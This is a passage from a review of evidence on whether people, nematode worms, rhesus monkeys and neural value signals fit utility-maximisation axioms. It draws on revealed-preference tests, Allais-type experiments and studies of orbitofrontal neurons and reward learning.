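Choice frequencies can also hide real cycles. Suppose another professor prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two days out of three, and reverses all three preferences on the remaining day. Her choice frequencies are the same as the first professor's, although her preferences are cyclic every day. To tell the two professors apart, we would have to ask each of them about all three pairs on the same day. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive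 preferences might also explain their data, but prefer the simpler model. Birnbaum's (2011) reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts their assumption that a person draws afresh from a mixture of preferences at each choice with another way of analysing such data.

In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor defend Tversky's explanation. Using data from six replications of his task, they fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model described most individuals very well, and many of them had majority cycles of the kind it predicts. However, *Risky decision making* (2016) cites three attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment that did not reproduce his pattern. Some people probably compare gambles feature by feature, and this can produce cycles in their preferences when the gambles are designed to cause them.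 But the evidence for widespread cycles in human preferences is much weaker than the evidence for the Allais pattern.

### Fitting a utility function to purchases

We can also test for a utility function without using gambles. A revealed-preference test checks whether a set of observed choices could have come from maximising some utility function.

Suppose a shopper makes two trips and spends all of her £10 budget each time. On the first, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On the second, apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. At the first prices, her second basket would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £8. At the second prices, her first basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = £8.

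If she always likes having more fruit, no utility function fits these purchases. On the first trip she could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining £2 on two more apples. She didn't, so the first basket must have higher utility than the second. The same reasoning about the second trip implies that the second basket must have higher utility than the first.

With more than two trips, the contradiction may be a cycle in which the first basket is better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if a finite set of purchases contains no such contradiction, then all of them fit some utility function that always increases with more goods. The test assumes that the shopper's tastes stayed the same between trips.

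Afriat also proposed a score for how consistent a person's choices are. A basket counts as passed over only if it cost less than some fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the efficiency score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here, each rejected basket cost 80 per cent of what she spent, so at e = 0.8 neither counts as passed over, and her score is 0.8. A score of 1 means a utility function fits her choices exactly, while 0.8 suggests she could be wasting up to a fifth of her money by her own standards.

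Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this score in an experiment with nearly 1,200 members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue and a red account. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with equal odds. The exchange rate between blue and red tokens varied at random from round to round, so the sets of available options often crossed. People's choices can contradict each other only if these sets cross. If our shopper had faced the same prices on both trips but had more money on the second, she would have passed whatever she bought, as long as she spent everything.

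The average score was about 0.88, and scores varied widely within and between social groups. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. According to an earlier version of the study, the researchers adjusted this figure for current income, education and family structure, and it changed little when they also adjusted for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

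This is some of the best evidence that inconsistent choices go with worse results outside the laboratory, as coherence arguments predict. But the study doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. People who find arithmetic easy, or who take care over dull tasks, may score higher and also manage money better. Nor is consistency enough for good decisions. Suppose a participant always puts everything into red, even when she could have 100 blue tokens or only 50 red ones. She then has an even chance of winning 50 tokens instead of an even chance of winning 100. She still scores a perfect 1, because a utility function that puts almost all the weight on red tokens fits all her choices.

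### Are the violations mistakes?

If people break an axiom by accident, the axiom could still describe what they are trying to do. Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether a violation was an accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even researchers who favour simple explanations can't rule out that a person is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. To distinguish what people want from their mistakes, researchers have to find out what people think of their choices afterwards.

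When Allais first showed Savage a problem of this kind, Savage gave the common answers, but he later reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He also thought some departures from his theory were sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to calculate the digit, even if this cost more than the bet was worth.

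In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave 29 participants choices like Allais's and showed them arguments for and against the independence axiom. Most of those who had violated the axiom kept their answers. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 and 2025, which met more modern standards, reached a similar result.

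Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the axioms. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six rules, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, a participant could either have a choice determined by the rule or choose for herself. The transitivity rule, for instance, would give her A over C if she had already chosen A over B and B over C. The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the rules. If someone had accepted a rule and then broken it, the experimenters showed her the rule beside her choices. She could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine what she was paid.

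About 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule. To check that they weren't just being agreeable, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would mean choosing C over A in the case above. Only about 10 per cent accepted these. But people who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

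When participants saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In another 37 per cent, they still wanted the rule to choose for them and still wanted the options it would have rejected. The changed choices suggest that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. These participants may not have understood the conflict, may not have thought it worth fixing, or may see a rule as good advice in general but not in this case.

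Two papers from 2026 make the result look less secure. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the axiom that adding another option should not change which of two options someone prefers. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But they found that people treat violations as mistakes only for this axiom and transitivity, and found no evidence that they do so for independence. They suggest that the other axioms may be so complicated that people don't recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

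Herweg and colleagues thought the earlier design made the axioms look too good by placing them next to absurd alternatives. They left the absurd rules out, let everyone reconsider their choices whether or not they had accepted a rule, and used gambles that people might have a reason to choose against an axiom. One of their problems looks like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
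| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, against 38 per cent for the second, so it is better by any ordinary standard. But someone who chooses the first lottery may get the outcome in the last column, where they win nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of the 90 participants chose the second lottery.

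In the new experiment, acceptance of the axioms ranged from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant later corrected it and endorsed the axiom, and intentional if she kept her choice and rejected the axiom. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could clearly categorise about half the participants. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent violated at least one intentionally. About a quarter of all participants therefore rejected some axiom in both their choices and their statements.

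The two experiments had different results on transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck found little attachment to intransitive choices, while Herweg and colleagues later found that intentional violations of transitivity outnumbered mistaken ones. The gambles probably explain much of the difference, since Herweg and colleagues chose theirs to bring out regret. Earlier researchers had found that regret has much less effect when people read a description of each lottery than when they see the outcomes lined up in columns. If the layout of a table can change people's intentional choices, it is hard to say which choices express their real preferences.

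Herweg and colleagues summarise several studies in which people, on the whole, became more consistent with expected utility when they faced the same gambles repeatedly or could revise their answers. This gives some support to the claim that reflection makes agents more coherent. But reflection works best when people agree that two situations are the same if the axioms treat them as the same. Someone who thinks regret is a real harm doesn't agree, and more reflection may only make her surer of her answer. The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks humans break the axioms partly because they take account of such features of the context.

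### What gambles can't tell us about life goals

In nearly all these experiments, the outcomes are sums of money, which are already on one scale. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study earned about $14 for an hour's work. A person might make perfectly consistent choices about such sums and still have no consistent way to weigh her career against looking after her father.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than retrieving preferences they already have. Someone deciding whether to move abroad may think about duty, adventure and loneliness, and may have to work out how much each should count. Someone choosing between two lotteries is spared most of this work, because the experimenter has already decided which features matter and given each a number.

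The usual format also hides any preferential gaps, because participants have to pick one option from every pair, as Tversky's did with gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people report indifference, but even that wouldn't distinguish being indifferent between two options from being unable to compare them.

Many important decisions can't be repeated in the way these methods require. Tversky offered each pair of gambles 20 times to tell a cycle in someone's preferences from a change of mind. Nobody decides 20 times whether to have a first child, and having the child may change what a person wants. People making that decision also have to guess the probabilities, whereas Tversky's participants were given them exactly.

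So people could fail every laboratory test and still have one lasting aim. A researcher who has devoted her life to curing a disease might give the common answers to Allais's problem, and might be careless about tokens because she wants to get back to her research. Someone who has taken up and abandoned five careers could pass every test. To find out whether a person has one terminal goal, we would have to follow her for years and see what she gives up for it, whether she keeps pursuing it when her circumstances change, and whether she would resist losing it.

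## Choice experiments with animals

Animals can't tell us whether they regard an inconsistent choice as a mistake, but a monkey will choose between amounts of juice hundreds of times a day for months, which few people would do. Experiments with animals also help show how much of a mind an agent needs to choose consistently. If creatures with very simple nervous systems pass consistency tests that people fail, passing is not a good sign of intelligence.

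### Worms choosing between bacteria

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, gave a revealed-preference test to a microscopic worm with only 302 neurons. The worms chose between ordinary bacteria and a better kind on which they grow faster.

A suction clamp held each worm at the border between two streams, one for each food. The worm could swing its head to feed in either stream. It swallows by contracting its throat, and the experimenters counted these contractions, or "pumps", from their electrical signals. The worm can't pump in both streams at once, so pumps play the part of money. Diluting a food raises its price, because the worm then needs more pumps to swallow the same number of bacteria.

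In the experiment, 203 worms each fed for 12 minutes at one of seven combinations of food densities. Some had spent the previous day with both foods. The worms ate more of a food when it was denser, and if the better food was dilute enough, they used most of their pumps on the other. Their average choices never contradicted each other, whether or not they already knew the foods.

A utility function that economists often use for human shoppers fitted the averages well:

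U = (βx^ρ + (1−β)y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here x and y are the amounts eaten of the better and the ordinary food, and β is the weight on the better food. A lower ρ means that each food loses value faster as the worm eats more of it. If β and ρ are both ½, eating one unit of each food gives a utility of 1, while eating two units of just one food gives ½, so a worm with this function would prefer a mixed diet.

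Katzen and colleagues calculate that even worms that divided their pumps at random would have passed the test 87 per cent of the time. On a stricter set of eleven combinations, random choice would pass only 6 per cent of the time. They estimate that real worms would pass at least 98 per cent of the time, but this is a prediction from a curve fitted to the first seven combinations. Each worm faced only one combination, so the experiment could not test whether individual worms chose consistently. It shows only that their average choices were consistent, which can be true even if individual worms' choices are not.

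### How a worm can pass without a goal

The worms pumped at about the same speed in both streams, so their diet depended on how long their heads stayed on each side. Katzen and colleagues suggest that food-detecting neurons shorten the head's swings towards one side and lengthen those towards the other. They prove that a worm will always pass the test if it never spends a smaller share of its pumps on a food when that food becomes denser relative to the other.

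Suppose the better food has density 1 and the ordinary food density 2, and the next day the densities are swapped. If the worm spends a share f of its pumps on the better food on the first day, it eats f units of that food and 2(1−f) units of the ordinary food. Eating the same meal on the second day would take f/2 + 2(1−f) of its pumps, which is less than its whole budget only if f is more than two thirds. Similarly, eating the second day's meal on the first day would take less than the whole budget only if the worm spent less than a third of its pumps on the better food on the second day.

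The worm therefore contradicts itself if it spends more than two thirds of its pumps on the better food when that food is scarce, and less than a third when it is plentiful. A worm that follows the rule can't do this, and even one that chose its share at random each day would do it only one time in nine. With two foods, any longer chain of contradictions contains a direct one like this, so a worm that follows the rule never contradicts itself, however many combinations it meets.

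The worm only has to respond to the difference between its two sides, which a machine with two sensors and a hinge could also do. It doesn't need to represent a goal, remember earlier meals or calculate a utility. The researchers recorded one type of food-sensing neuron, and its activity tracked neither the utility of the worm's diet nor the worm's preference for the better food, although other neurons might.

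It is also unclear what the worms would be maximising. A worm that wanted as much food as possible would feed only from the denser stream. A worm that wanted to grow as fast as possible would usually do the same. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the ordinary food, so the ordinary food would give more growth whenever it was more than about 16 per cent denser. A worm that wanted as much of the better food as possible would feed only from that stream. The worms actually fed from both streams. Katzen and colleagues suggest that they may benefit from variety or from checking the other side for something better, but also that they may be unable to stop a swing of the head quickly. In that last case, the apparent taste for a mixed diet in their utility function would reflect a limit on their movement.

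Passing the test is therefore evidence only that a utility function describes the worms' choices. The worms could pass without a stored objective, and certainly without a fixed goal. The same is true of people, although they may pass by other means. Katzen and colleagues reproduce the choices of one human participant who had a perfect record without following the worms' rule.

The worms' choices were also less consistent in other experiments. When researchers offered them pairs of attractive odours, their preferences were mostly transitive, and adding a third odour usually didn't change their preference between the first two, but there were many exceptions to both findings. Katzen and colleagues cite both results and point out that choices between pairs of single items are a different kind of test, because they don't involve amounts and prices.

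### Monkeys and the continuity axiom

Monkeys can learn to read amounts and probabilities from a screen, so experimenters can give them choices much more like those in human experiments. For *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues trained four male rhesus monkeys for more than 10,000 trials each. Two of them learned that a bar's height showed how much juice they could win and its width showed how likely they were to win it.

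A typical test offered a monkey a choice between 0.25 ml of juice for certain and a gamble that gave either 0.5 ml or nothing. Under the continuity axiom, the monkey should take the certain juice if the chance of getting 0.5 ml is low enough, and the gamble if that chance is high enough. All four monkeys switched in this way. When the certain amount rose to 0.35 ml, they took the gamble only at a higher chance of getting 0.5 ml. Two of the monkeys also complied with the axiom in more complicated tests where every option was a gamble.

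A monkey would have failed the test if it had always chosen the option with the larger possible amount and looked at probabilities only to break ties. It would have preferred a 10 per cent chance of 0.5 ml to a certain 0.25 ml, and would have done so at any probability above zero. It could still have had a complete and transitive ranking of the options, but giving each option a single number could not have represented that ranking. The monkeys in the experiment evidently traded amounts against probabilities.

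The monkeys also met the transitivity axiom in all 141 sets of three certain amounts, but this only required preferring more juice to less. The continuity result is more informative, but the stakes were small. People who reject continuity usually have in mind something like risking death for $10, whereas the monkeys risked missing half a millilitre of juice. An agent could also violate the axiom only when the probabilities are too small for any experiment to include.

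The monkeys' attitudes to risk shifted. In the second half of a session, they switched to the gamble at a probability 2 to 10 percentage points lower than in the first half, perhaps because they had already drunk a lot. One monkey's switching points also drifted considerably over longer periods. A utility function could describe each monkey's choices on a given day, but the function changed over time.

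### Monkeys and the independence axiom

In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three rhesus monkeys 36 tests each of the axiom that people break in Allais's problem. Half the tests resembled that problem. Suppose option A is 0.25 ml of juice for certain, and option B is a 30 per cent chance of 0.5 ml, a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 ml and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both include a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 ml. If we replace that with nothing in both, A becomes C, a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 ml, and B becomes D, a 30 per cent chance of 0.5 ml. According to the axiom, a monkey that prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

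The monkeys' preferences significantly reversed in only 9 of the 108 tests, and eight of these reversals came from one monkey. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues note that this is less often than in human studies. But because the monkeys faced each choice many times, the researchers could also look for smaller shifts, such as a monkey choosing A over B 60 per cent of the time and C over D 80 per cent of the time. They found significant shifts in 50 of the tests. The largest shift in the tests like Allais's came from a monkey that chose the safer option about 51 percentage points more often in the second pair than in the first.

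Not all of these shifts break the axiom. In the other half of the tests, the researchers multiplied every chance of winning by the same fraction. Suppose a monkey chooses the better option more reliably when the difference in expected utility is larger. Cutting all the chances to a quarter would reduce expected utilities of 8 and 6 to 2 and 1.5. The difference falls from 2 to 0.5, so the monkey will choose the better option less reliably even if it obeys the axiom. This can't happen in the tests like Allais's, because the difference in expected utility stays the same. Of those 54 tests, 22 showed a significant shift, which is better evidence that the monkeys broke the axiom.

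The researchers compared these shifts with 39 human studies and concluded that they were similar in frequency and strength. Because monkeys and humans had faced different gambles, the researchers had to use each species' choices to predict how it would have chosen in the other's gambles. The predicted direction of the monkeys' shift matched the human result in 82 per cent of the studies. Always guessing the more common human direction would have been right in 67 per cent, so the monkeys did resemble humans, but not closely.

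Most of the monkeys' shifts also went the opposite way from the usual answers to Allais's problem. In 41 of the 50, the monkeys favoured the safer option more in the second pair than in the first. Prospect theory fitted all three monkeys better than expected utility theory did, but the fitted probability weights differed from those usually found in people. People tend to overweight small probabilities, whereas the curve fitted to one monkey gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of only about 3 per cent.

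### Stanovich's argument

Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that humans are sometimes less consistent than other animals because human minds are more complex. This contrasts with a common explanation that people break the axioms because they lack the computing power to follow them. In his view, an animal with simple wants in a simple world can follow the axioms easily, and he gives three reasons why humans find it harder.

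People respond to features of the context that an experimenter may leave out. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds several but politely leaves the last one. If we count only "apple" and "no apple" as outcomes, her preference seems to reverse when there are other apples in the bowl. An animal with no concept of manners would take the apple in both cases, and so would look more consistent than the guest.

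People also value things for what they represent. A woman might refuse £500 for her late mother's ring, although she wouldn't pay £50 for an identical ring in a shop. Her prices would be inconsistent if the two rings were the same good, but to her they are different goods. An animal that wanted rings only for their shine would value both equally.

Stanovich's other reason is that people judge their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. If she buys a packet on Monday, throws it away on Tuesday and buys another on Wednesday, her choices conflict because she sometimes acts on the craving and sometimes on her judgement of it. She may even reflect on that judgement and decide she agrees with it. A rat that craves nicotine presumably has no opinion about the craving, so its choices don't conflict in this way.

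A 2007 experiment by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, which Zilhão describes in *Cognition and Rationality*, seems to support Stanovich. Chimpanzees played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair. The chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above nothing and nearly always made selfish ones, as a player who cared only about its own winnings would. In a 2006 experiment with people, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the front of the brain, and participants then accepted more unfair offers.

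But rejecting an unfair offer doesn't break any axiom. Suppose a player gets one unit of utility for each pound she receives and loses three units if she accepts an offer below £3. She will consistently reject £2, because accepting is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0. The chimpanzees showed no concern for fairness in this game, which fits Stanovich's view that animals have simpler wants than people, but it isn't evidence that their choices were more consistent.

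The monkeys' choices are a better test because they concern the axioms directly. The monkeys broke the independence axiom when choosing between juice rewards, where manners, sentimental value and disapproval of one's own desires are unlikely to matter. Such violations therefore do not require a complex mind. The way monkeys respond to probabilities is enough to produce them, and part of the human pattern may have a similar cause.

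The monkeys' low rate of outright reversals gives Stanovich some support, but they had practised for months and made tens of thousands of choices, which Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues think may explain the low rate. People also tend to become more consistent with repetition. To find out whether monkeys are by nature more consistent than people, we would have to give people as much practice with the same gambles.

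### Three meanings of rationality

The biologist Alex Kacelnik argued in 2006 that researchers on animals use "rational" in three senses:

- Psychological rationality concerns how an agent reaches its choices. A creature is rational in this sense if its beliefs and desires fit together and lead it to act.
- Economic rationality concerns whether choices are consistent, so that a utility function fits them.
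- Biological rationality concerns whether behaviour maximises fitness.

It is possible to meet one of these standards and fail another. In the bacteria experiment, the average worm met the economic standard without, as far as anyone knows, having beliefs or reasons. Someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's problem may have a clear reason, such as fear of regret, and still break an axiom. A couple who decide to have no children may choose consistently but do nothing to spread their genes.

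Zilhão uses these distinctions to criticise Stanovich. He reads Stanovich as assuming that natural selection makes animals biologically rational, that this normally makes them economically rational too, and that human complexity breaks the connection. As Kacelnik pointed out, an agent that always maximises its genetic success is consistent by definition. But its choices between foods may still look inconsistent to an experimenter, because the best choice for its genes may change with its circumstances.

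For example, suppose a bird does best to choose small, quick meals when starving and large, slow ones when well fed. If an experimenter adds a third option that leaves the bird hungrier, the bird may reverse its preference between the first two. An experimenter who didn't know the bird was hungrier would conclude that an irrelevant option had changed the bird's preference.

Something similar happened in experiments with starlings by Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik, which Zilhão cites. Adding a poor option seemed to change which of two others the birds preferred, but whether this effect appeared depended on differences in the birds' bodily states. Their choices between foods failed a test of consistency, though a utility function that took account of their bodily state might have fitted those choices. Theoretical models suggest that selection can even favour intransitive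 choices.

Zilhão warns that redefining the options whenever choices look inconsistent risks leaving the theory without content. Hunger is a better explanation than most, because experimenters can control it and see whether the effect goes away. They could test some of Stanovich's human examples the same way, for instance by checking whether the polite guest takes the last apple when nobody is watching.

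Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees do no better than people at rational action, but his argument doesn't establish this. Although he is right that we can't infer from evolution that animals choose consistently, they might still break the axioms less often than people do. Experiments would have to test that, and he doesn't compare how often each species fails. Stanovich's three reasons could still explain why people have extra ways to be inconsistent, even if no animal is perfectly consistent.

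### Does consistency increase with intelligence?

Among people, consistency seems to go with some kinds of mental ability. Katzen and colleagues cite studies in which children's scores on a revealed-preference test were related to their mathematical ability, and in which patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe scored lower. The link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch household panel is further evidence for this.

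No similar trend is apparent across species. Male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order, and even slime moulds, which have no neurons, have made transitive choices. Rhesus monkeys are surely more intelligent than either, yet they break the independence axiom. The tests were different, though, so we can't rank the species by their results. No one has tested an individual worm on 25 choices, as was done with the Dutch participants, and one worm might score much lower than the average of a large group.

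Whether a creature passes one of these tests is therefore only weak evidence of how intelligent it is. How hard it is to choose consistently depends partly on how many things the creature has to compare. A worm choosing between two foods can be consistent by following one rule for moving its head, while a person may have to weigh money against manners, keepsakes and her opinion of her own habits. A more capable mind may be better at such comparisons but also have more of them to make, so its choices could become more or less consistent as it develops.

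## Brain recordings and simulated agents with several needs

A utility function can describe choices that come from something much simpler, such as a worm's rule for swinging its head, so researchers have to look inside an animal's brain to find out whether it compares its options by giving each one a number. They have found many neurons whose activity rises or falls with how much an animal likes what is on offer, but they disagree about whether the animal uses this activity to choose. Other researchers have built simulated agents with needs like hunger and thirst, and compared agents that combine their needs into one reward with agents that keep them separate.

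### One scale for every option

According to the common-currency view, the brain converts everything that matters about each option into a single quantity and then compares the quantities. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) lists some of the inputs to this quantity: the size of a reward, its probability, its delay and the effort it requires. If the view is right, something in the brain corresponds to the utility function that describes an animal's choices.

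Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to a smell associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments with monkeys in which some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and others tracked the value of the chosen juice. A circuit that compared two values and registered the result would need signals like these.

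Brain scans suggest something similar in people. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, report that the same areas respond to how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces. Walasek and Brown reject the common-currency view and think other theories can explain these findings.

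### Neurons that follow indifference curves

A more demanding test uses options that each contain two goods. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz let two rhesus monkeys choose between combinations of two drinks, such as blackcurrant juice with grape juice. Bars on a screen showed how much of each drink an option contained.

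In one case, a monkey was equally likely to choose 0.8 ml of blackcurrant alone or 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. It would therefore give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. If we plot the amounts of the two drinks on a graph and join the combinations that the monkey likes equally, we get an indifference curve. The monkey prefers combinations on higher curves.

A neuron that represents the value of the whole option should respond equally to any two points on the same curve, and its response should change steadily from one curve to the next. A neuron that represents only the amount of blackcurrant would respond differently to 0.8 ml of blackcurrant alone and 0.3 ml with grape, although the monkey likes them equally.

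Pastor-Bernier and colleagues recorded 694 neurons and tested each with at least nine combinations. When both options contained some drink, 391 neurons responded to the task. In 152 of these (39 per cent), activity differed between curves but not significantly along a curve. It rose with the monkey's preference in 107 of them and fell in the other 45. Another 57 neurons responded differently to combinations that the monkey liked equally, and a separate group of 144 tracked the amount of just one drink.

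Neurons selected for fitting the curves will fit them, so it matters how they respond to new combinations. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues compared 585 responses to 396 new combinations with the curves they had already drawn from neural activity, and over 90 per cent fell within the margin of error. A computer program could also use the activity to tell apart options on different curves more than 80 per cent of the time, but it did no better than chance with options on the same curve.

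These recordings are good evidence that some neurons carry information about the value of a whole option. But the options contained only drinks, and the researchers discarded trials from 163 neurons because the monkeys had drunk enough to change how they traded one drink for the other. The results support the idea that monkeys value two drinks on a common scale while their thirst stays roughly constant. A monkey might still have no such scale for comparing a drink with safety or company.

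### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. They use "value" to mean an amount that an item has on its own, on a scale that covers every kind of good.

Many choices don't require a common scale. Someone offered an orange or a car only has to know whether she is thirsty or needs to get somewhere. Even when several features matter, people can compare options one feature at a time, as some probably do with Tversky's gambles, without giving any option an overall score. In laboratory studies that Hayden and Niv cite, people tend to look up one feature for all the options before moving on to the next.

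Honeybees show how a signal can correlate with value in a system that never calculates that value. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about twenty ways, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout typically checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If a site seems good enough, she signals this to other bees, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. An observer would find that the bees' signals correlated with the overall quality of the sites, although no bee had calculated it.

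### What a correlation can establish

A neuron whose firing correlates with value may be responding to value or to something else that varies with it. A monkey that expects more juice may also pay closer attention, move faster and be more aroused. Hayden and Niv point out that all of these affect activity in the regions that researchers associate with value.

Neurons that only identify a reward can seem to follow its value. Suppose an experiment uses three juices, and each neuron fires at its own arbitrary rate for each juice. The three rates have six possible orders. Firing increases from the least liked juice to the most liked in one order and decreases in another, so a third of the neurons would appear to follow value. Pastor-Bernier's experiment is much less open to this objection, because it used many more options and the neurons responded similarly to different mixtures that the monkeys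 liked equally.

The signals might also come after the comparison instead of feeding into it. In a 1999 experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Defenders of the common-currency view can reply that neurons adjust their limited range of firing rates to the options available. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that these neurons represent a preference between the options.

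Of the 152 neurons in Pastor-Bernier's study that followed the curves, 51 represented the value of the chosen option regardless of the alternative. But this signal could be a result of the choice rather than one of its causes. The two options contained the same drinks in varying amounts, so the researchers could not test for neurons that represent the value of one particular option whether or not the monkey chooses it.

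Better recordings also can't show whether neurons track value, because experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. For instance, drawing someone's attention to a snack can make her more likely to choose it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with such preferences. That activity could reflect a rise in the snack's value to her, or a change in her preference while its value stays the same. Hayden and Niv argue that we have no independent measure of value to tell us which.

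Hayden and Niv propose a test that would rule out many of the other explanations. Monkeys would learn one picture that means 0.05 ml of juice and another that means 0.10 ml. The experimenters would then show two 0.05 ml offers together for the first time. If the neurons represent value, they should respond to the pair as they do to the single 0.10 ml offer, even if each extra drop is worth less than the one before, because the total amount is the same. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test when they were writing.

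Researchers can also interfere with the neurons to see whether choices change. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that experiments which damaged or inactivated the region had conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off one part of the region did not change economic choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They discuss an alternative in which the region represents how a task or environment is organised. This helps an animal predict outcomes, and value is only one of the things it can predict.

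### Learning what to do

If the brain doesn't usually calculate values, it needs some other way to learn from rewards. Hayden and Niv suggest that it learns tendencies to act. In one method, called actor-critic learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" stores a tendency towards each action. The tendency towards an action grows when the action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and shrinks when it leads to less.

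Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that the agent always pulls the third lever. The agent then gets as much juice as it can, but we can't tell from the tendencies that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

Hayden and Niv find support for this idea in a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better one from the punishing pair, they tended to choose the punishing option. This would make no sense if they had learned values, since the rewarding option sometimes paid them and the punishing one sometimes cost them. But if they had learned tendencies,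 they would have a habit of choosing the better punishing option and avoiding the worse rewarding one. A value scale that adjusts to the available options might also explain the result, and Hayden and Niv concede that such scales can explain some similar effects of context.

Their alternative removes the common scale from choice, but not entirely from learning. If food, water and pain all change the same tendencies, something has to determine how much each one changes them. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning models assume a common currency for rewards in this sense, although it need not be as consistent as economists require. An animal might therefore use a single scale for learning but seldom for choosing.

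### A separate value for each kind of reward

An animal could also learn about each kind of reward separately and combine what it has learned only when it has to act. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a model to explain how quickly animals adapt to new needs. In one experiment it describes, rats learned to associate one lever with a pleasant sugary drink and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics a lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately went to the salt lever.

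If a rat had stored only one value for each lever, the salt lever's value would have been low, and the rat would have had to taste the salt again before the value could rise. In the Reward Bases model, the animal learns a value Vᵢ for each kind of reward i. When it moves from situation x to situation x′, it changes its estimate Vᵢ(x) in proportion to the error

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x),

where rᵢ(x) is the amount of that reward it receives and γ is a discount on later rewards. To choose, it combines the estimates using weights mᵢ that reflect its current needs:

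V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x).

Suppose a rat has learned that the salt lever gives 5 units of salt and the sugar lever gives 3 units of sugar. The rat normally dislikes strong salt, so the weight on salt is −1 and the weight on sugar is 1. The salt lever is worth −5 and the sugar lever 3. If a lack of salt changes the weight on salt to 1, the salt lever is immediately worth 5, and the rat prefers it without learning anything new.

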